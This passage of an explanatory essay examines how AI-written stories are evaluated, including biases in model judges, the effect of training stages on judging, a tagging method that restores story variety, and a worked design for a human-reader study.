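Some of that weakness comes from the scoring. The model gave human stories an average of 4.90 for creativity, so it hardly distinguished between them. A model that has to choose between two stories might do better. Noisy human ratings would also limit the correlation, however good the judge was. But neither problem explains why the model preferred AI stories so consistently when people did not.

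*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows that checking a judge in advance may not be enough. Its researchers combined several model judges and tuned them on older stories, where their scores correlated at 0.64 with people's average ratings. On the new pairs, the combined judge picked the reasoning model's story 59 times out of 60, while the students gave those stories 55% of their votes.

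The contrast between those two figures is a little misleading. If 55% of readers preferred the same side in every pair, a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would choose that side every time. The DeepSeek results are harder to explain this way, because the students leaned towards V3 while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences.

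One possible cause is that preference training makes a model favor predictable text, including when it judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* with two families of small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They took copies from each stage of training and had each copy write stories and judge 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

Training made the stories more predictable, by 7% to 9% in one model family and 24% to 25% in the other, but barely changed the judges' preference for predictable stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, they estimated that this preference grew by less than one percentage point, and they could rule out growth of much more than five points even for the pairs that differed most. So typicality bias in the training data may change how a model writes more than how it judges.

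They found a different problem when they checked whether the judges could tell a story from the same words in random order.

| Stage of training | OLMo-2 chose the real story as "more creative" | As "better" | Zephyr chose the real story as "more creative" | As "better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 95% | 100% | 88% | 97% |
| After instruction training | 47% | 97% | 13% | 88% |
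| After preference training | 47% | 98% | 40% | 98% |

After instruction training, Zephyr picked the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Most of the other trained judges tended to choose whichever text came first. Training also made the judges favour longer stories when the question was about creativity.

These models had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, which would probably detect scrambled text. The check is still worth copying because it takes almost no effort and shows when a model can't judge the quality it is asked to rate. Model judges can help to remove broken stories or check whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for. The evidence so far doesn't support replacing people with them on questions of originality or depth.

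### Variety is not quality

Some complaints about AI writing concern sameness, which developers can reduce without asking anyone to rate a story. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates a model's choice of subject from how it writes about that subject.

During initial training, the researchers put short tags, such as topic, location and characters, before each passage, so the model learned to produce a wide range of tags as well as text. In instruction training, it learned to write good responses to given tags, but they kept this stage from changing which tags it would choose. When someone asks the finished model for a story, it first writes its own tags and then a story that fits them.

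Asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", a conventionally trained model wrote about a girl called Alice with a heart as vast as the ocean. The tagged model chose Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein. The researchers measured variety by entropy, which is higher when the stories are spread more evenly over many names, places, genres and other features. The largest model they trained had 2.5 billion parameters:

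- Before instruction training, the conventional model scored 8.56.
- After ordinary instruction training, it scored 6.88.
- With the new method, the score after instruction training was 8.30.

The new method recovered 1.42 of the 1.68 points lost with ordinary training, or about 85%, and did about as well as ordinary training on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But developers have to add the tags from the start, because most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used them only in instruction training.

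A model judge rated the quality of these stories, so it is unclear whether people would think they were good. Stories in a collection can have many different settings and still be confused. The Baghdad story, for example, introduces a young woman named Amira, then gives the characters' names as Mir Hussein and Abbey.

Nik Khah and Bahreini ran into the same problem when they tried to produce unusual stories of normal quality. Asking the model for something improbable had no effect on how predictable its stories were. Increasing the randomness made them less predictable but also less coherent. In one story, a river appears on a map shortly before the text says it hasn't existed for centuries. The two researchers rated eight pairs of stories without knowing how each story had been made, and in six pairs they thought the more predictable story was both better and more creative. Eight pairs is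 a tiny sample, but the result shows why a measure of variety needs a quality rating alongside it.

### An evaluation of twenty story pairs

Suppose a developer wants to compare a new model's stories with stories by human writers. She chooses 20 premises and gets one AI story and one human story for each, all about 500 words long. She uses the first story the model writes for each premise and removes anything that would identify the author.

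She recruits 40 general readers and 10 people with professional training in writing. Everyone reads all 20 pairs over four sessions, because she needs many answers from each person to learn about individual tastes. After each pair, they answer four questions:

1. Which story did you enjoy more?
2. Which story gave you more to think about?
3. Which story was less like others you have read?
4. Would you call either story shallow?

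For the first three, readers have to choose but can mark the choice as a toss-up. Half of them see the AI story first, and half answer the second question before the first. A week later they reread the pairs and answer again without seeing their old answers. She asks them to guess which stories were by AI only after that, since asking earlier would make them look for clues. The reading alone takes each person more than three hours, so 50 people need well over 150 paid hours.

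Imagine that the general readers enjoyed the AI story more in 62% of their 800 comparisons, but found the human story deeper in 62%. The share of comparisons in which one reader gave both answers could be anywhere from 24% to 62%, so the developer has to count the combinations:

| | AI story gave more to think about | Human story gave more to think about |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed the AI story more | 30% | 32% |
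| Enjoyed the human story more | 8% | 30% |

In 32% of comparisons, a reader enjoyed the AI story more but found the human one deeper. Some of these answers will be careless or reflect only a slight preference, so she checks how many readers gave the same pair of answers a week later. She then looks at the fourth question, because a story can be less deep than the other without being shallow. If readers enjoyed the AI story more and called it shallow both times in 10% of all comparisons, that is good evidence of a gap between liking and judged quality within the same person.

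If the trained readers preferred the human stories on every question, that would be a gap between the two groups, and she should report their answers separately. If the general readers enjoyed the AI stories less on the second reading but enjoyed the human ones about as much as before, that would give some support to the complaint that AI stories soon grow dull.

Twenty pairs are too few to detect small differences reliably. If the AI's share of the votes varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the 62% would be about 9 points. Reducing it much would require more pairs rather than more readers.

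Averaging the two main answers would hide the difference between them. The AI stories won 62% of the votes for enjoyment and 38% for depth, which averages to 50% and looks like a tie. If the developer trained a separate reward model for each question, it could let users decide how much each should count. A user could then give depth less weight for a birthday verse than for a short story.
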